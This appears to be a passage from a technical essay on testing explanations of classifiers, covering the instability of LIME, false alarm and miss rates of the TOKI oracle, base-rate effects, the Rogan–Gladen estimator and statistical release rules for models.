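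The real reasons are harder to establish when nobody has planted them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given ten paragraphs of text and a question about book sales. The model replied that the text did not give the answer. It reported that only one paragraph had mattered, but removing any of the ten changed its reply. The study calls this mistaken introspection. That may be right, but some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since it is hard to see why removing an irrelevant paragraph should make a missing answer appear.

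### Repeating an unstable explanation

*S-LIME* (2021) tested how much LIME's explanations vary by running it 100 times on the same prediction by a random forest, with 1,000 altered copies of the input per run, and recording the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed. If an oracle adds up the scores of the top words, a change in the last two places can reverse a close verdict.

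Using more copies makes the explanation more stable. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) compared LIME's explanations of text classifiers at different sample sizes and warns against small samples such as 500, which some earlier studies had used. The number of copies needed depends on the dataset, and *S-LIME* adds that it is difficult to know without repeated runs. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls explanations stable if repeated runs under the same conditions are statistically equal. This is stricter than an oracle requires, because the scores can vary as long as the verdict stays the same.

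A tester can therefore repeat the whole test and count the passes. If $r$ is the share of runs that pass, one reasonable rule is

$$D = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } r \ge 0.8 \\ \text{fail} & \text{if } r \le 0.2 \\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is a practical form of the probabilistic oracle that Barr and colleagues define, with a margin of 0.3 on either side of one half. Suppose the tester runs LIME 20 times. A prediction that passes half the time in the long run then has only about a 1% chance of a definite verdict, whereas a single run would always give one. A prediction that passes 90% of the time in the long run has a 96% chance of a pass. If the kettle review passes 11 of its 20 runs, the verdict is undecided.

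The undecided band that Cho and colleagues built into TOWER accounts for imprecise word embeddings but not for variation in LIME.

Repetition takes a lot of computing time. On HateXplain, 20 runs of TOKI with LIME would take about 47 minutes per prediction on a laptop, and the whole set more than 100 days. The tester can save most of this time by running the test five times and continuing only if the verdicts differ. But a prediction that passes half the time will still get the same verdict in all five runs in one case out of 16.

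A stable verdict can still be wrong. Explainers that use plain gradients involve no randomness, so they usually give the same explanation every time, whether or not it is faithful.

### When the standard is wrong

When people set the standard for an oracle, it repeats their mistakes. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a study in which crowdworkers saw explanations of a biased model, with different amounts of content that could make the model look fair and useful. As the title says, this "junk" led to support that the model did not deserve. An oracle built from such judgments would learn to pass the same explanations.

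Wrong human labels also distort the measured error rates. Among the predictions whose explanations people judged directly, TOKI gave fail verdicts to 14 that the annotators had called trustworthy. If TOKI was right about four of these, then 18 of its 28 fail verdicts were correct instead of 14. Rechecking the cases where the oracle and the labels disagree would help, but the recheck should also include some cases where they agree, because correcting labels only where they disagree can only make the oracle look better.

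### Counting false alarms and misses

Let $a$ be the share of untrustworthy predictions that the oracle fails, and $b$ the share of trustworthy predictions that it fails. The false alarm rate is then $b$, and the miss rate is $1-a$. Tung and colleagues treat "trustworthy" as the positive result, so their sensitivity is $1-b$ and their specificity is $a$. Many readers will expect the reverse from medicine. The G-mean is the square root of sensitivity times specificity, or $\sqrt{(1-b)\,a}$. For TOKI on the directly judged labels, it is $\sqrt{0.938 \times 0.737} = 0.83$.

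The G-mean treats both errors as equally serious and can hide large differences between them. An oracle that passes 90% of trustworthy predictions and catches 50% of untrustworthy ones has a G-mean of 0.67, the same as one that gets 67% of each right. Even an oracle that does worse than chance can have a respectable G-mean. Without its keywords, TOKI failed 59.7% of the trustworthy predictions and only 47.4% of the untrustworthy ones, so trustworthy predictions were more likely to fail. Its G-mean was still 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the confidence baseline and 0.5 for a coin flip.

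The difference $J = a - b$ is 0.675 for TOKI, 0.03 for confidence and -0.12 for TOKI without keywords.

A stricter threshold misses fewer untrustworthy predictions but raises more false alarms. Suppose that 78 of 1,000 predictions are untrustworthy. With TOKI's rates, a tester would get about 57 false alarms and 20 misses. A stricter threshold might catch 90% of the untrustworthy predictions but fail 20% of the trustworthy ones, which gives about 184 false alarms and 8 misses. The stricter threshold is worth using only if a miss does more harm than about ten false alarms. It is probably the better choice if a false alarm takes a minute of someone's time, but not if a false alarm stops a release.

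### Why half of the alarms are false

On the directly judged set, TOKI's verdicts compare with the labels as follows:

| | TOKI fails | TOKI passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Trustworthy | 14 | 212 | 226 |
| Total | 28 | 217 | 245 |

Only half of the fail verdicts are right, although TOKI wrongly fails just 6.2% of the trustworthy predictions. There are about twelve times as many trustworthy predictions, so a small share of them is as large as the share it catches of the others. This is the base-rate problem. If $\pi$ is the share of predictions that are untrustworthy, the probability that a fail verdict is right is

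$$P(\text{untrustworthy} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{a\pi}{a\pi + b(1-\pi)}$$

With TOKI's rates, this depends heavily on $\pi$:

| Untrustworthy predictions | Fail verdicts that are right | Pass verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 22% |
| 20% | 75% | 7% |
| 7.8% (the labelled set) | 50% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 0.1% |

A tester should trust a fail verdict less when the classifier is better. On the software issues, TOKI flagged about 31 of the 45 untrustworthy predictions but also about 81 trustworthy ones, so only 28% of its fail verdicts were right.

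None of this shows up in the accuracy figures. On the directly judged set, TOKI scores 92.2%, the same as an oracle that passes everything. On the software issues it scores 95.8%, while that oracle would score 98.0%.

The alarms are still useful for deciding what people should read. A person who reads only the 28 failed predictions in the directly judged set will find 14 of the 19 untrustworthy ones. A random sample of 28 would contain about two on average. The low precision is a problem mainly when nobody checks the alarms.

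### From single verdicts to a failure share

Suppose an oracle fails 10% of a new classifier's predictions. Some of these verdicts will be false alarms, and the oracle will also have missed some untrustworthy predictions, so 10% is not the true failure share. If $f$ is the observed share of fail verdicts, it consists of the untrustworthy predictions that the oracle catches and the trustworthy ones that it wrongly fails:

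$$f = a\pi + b(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the true failure share gives

$$\pi = \frac{f-b}{a-b}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that judge answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. The estimator also works for an oracle for reasons, as long as the tester has measured $a$ and $b$ on labelled predictions.

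With TOKI's rates and $f = 0.10$, the estimate is

$$\frac{0.10 - 0.062}{0.737 - 0.062} \approx 0.056$$

Out of 1,000 predictions, about 56 would be untrustworthy. The oracle would catch about 42 of these and miss about 15. It would also raise about 58 false alarms, which together with the 42 correct catches make up the 100 fail verdicts.

If $f$ is smaller than $b$, the estimate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments, and sets negative estimates to zero. This is sensible, but a zero does not prove that there are no bad predictions. A negative estimate may also mean that $b$ is lower for the new classifier than it was on the labelled predictions.

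The same study warns that the formula assumes constant error rates. TOKI's rates already vary between the five sets of labels in its benchmark. Depending on which set supplies $a$ and $b$, a 10% share of fail verdicts gives these estimates:

| Source of the error rates | Caught ($a$) | False alarms ($b$) | Estimated failure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroups | 63.8% | 2.6% | 12.1% |
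| HateXplain | 66.1% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Software issues | 68.9% | 3.7% | 9.7% |
| CAMS | 77.5% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Six further datasets | 73.7% | 6.2% | 5.6% |

The highest estimate is more than twice the lowest. Some of the variation is chance, and the labels come from different procedures, but a tester who relies on published error rates could easily be wrong by this much.

Comparing two models brings the same danger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one set of error rates for both can create a false difference between them. Suppose that 5% of each classifier's predictions are untrustworthy, but the oracle's false alarm rate is 6.2% for the first and 9% for the second, perhaps because the second has vaguer class names. Using 6.2% for both gives an estimate of 5% untrustworthy predictions for the first classifier and about 9% for the second.

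This bias grows as $J$ shrinks, because the formula divides by $J$, so the corrected estimate is unreliable when the oracle is weak. An error of one percentage point in $b$ shifts the estimate by about 1.4 points with TOKI ($J$ = 0.675) but by about 32 points with confidence ($J$ = 0.03).

### How uncertain the estimate is

The detection rate $a$ is 73.7% (14 of 19 untrustworthy cases), with a 95% interval from about 51% to 88%. The false alarm rate $b$ is 6.2% (14 of 226), with an interval from 3.7% to 10.1%. Although the interval for $b$ is narrower, it adds more uncertainty to the estimate for $f = 0.10$. Varying only $b$ over its interval moves the estimate between 0 and 9.0%, while varying only $a$ moves it between 4.6% and 8.5%. This is because the observed 10% is so close to the false alarm rate that a small increase in $b$ could account for nearly all of it.

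An approximate standard error for the estimate combines three sources of uncertainty, from $n$ tested predictions and from $n_0$ trustworthy and $n_1$ untrustworthy labelled ones:

$$SE \approx \frac{1}{a-b}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{n_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n_1}}$$

With 1,000 tested predictions, this gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the estimate of 5.6% has a 95% interval from almost zero to about 11%. About two thirds of the variance comes from $b$, a quarter from the tested predictions and less than a tenth from $a$. If few predictions are untrustworthy, labelling additional trustworthy ones therefore improves the estimate most, and they are also much easier to find. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a way to divide the labelling work between the two groups to shorten the interval.

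The approximation is poor near zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* instead repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of the tested papers and new error rates that fit the labelled cases. It takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Neither method accounts for error rates that differ on the new classifier.

If the tester repeats unstable explanations, $a$, $b$ and $f$ should all come from the full repeated procedure. The tester must also treat undecided verdicts the same way throughout, for example by counting them as fails. Otherwise, the formula corrects for the errors of a different oracle.

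### A rule for releasing a model

A release rule should use the upper bound, because a low estimate can result from too little data. Before testing, the tester sets a limit $L$ for the share of untrustworthy predictions and decides how many inputs to test. The model passes only if

$$\hat\pi + 1.645\,SE < L$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the estimate and 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound. Suppose $L$ is 8%. A classifier with 10% fail verdicts has an estimate of 5.6% but an upper bound of about 10%, so it is not ready for release. With 8% fail verdicts, the bound is about 7% and the classifier passes.

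The number of labelled predictions also limits how strict the rule can be. TOKI would be expected to fail about 6.2% of a flawless classifier's predictions. The estimate would then be zero, but its upper bound would still be about 4.3%. To enforce a limit of 2%, a tester needs more labelled predictions or an oracle with fewer false alarms.

The failure share does not show whether the failures have a common cause. The 56 untrustworthy predictions in the example could be unrelated, or they could all rest on the same header word. The second case would be more worrying, because a change in the header format could break them all at once. For images, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) addresses this by dividing every picture into blocks and ranking the blocks by importance. It then compares the rankings of several models over the whole dataset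 and tests whether the differences could be due to chance. A tag that always appears in the same corner should stand out more clearly in this comparison than in any single heatmap.

Rare but severe failures need a separate rule. If a bank's classifier rejects one applicant in 1,000 because of their sex, this adds only 0.1 percentage points to the failure share, so the classifier could still pass under an 8% limit. For decisions based on reasons like sex, the tester could block the release after a single confirmed case. A person has to confirm each alarm because most will be false.

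Random testing finds rare failures slowly. If one prediction in 1,000 has the severe fault and the oracle catches 73.7% of these, the tester needs about 4,100 predictions for a 95% chance of at least one correct alarm, and people must read about 250 false alarms. Choosing inputs where the fault would show takes much less work. For the bank, the tester could change only the applicant's sex in a few hundred borderline applications and see which decisions change.
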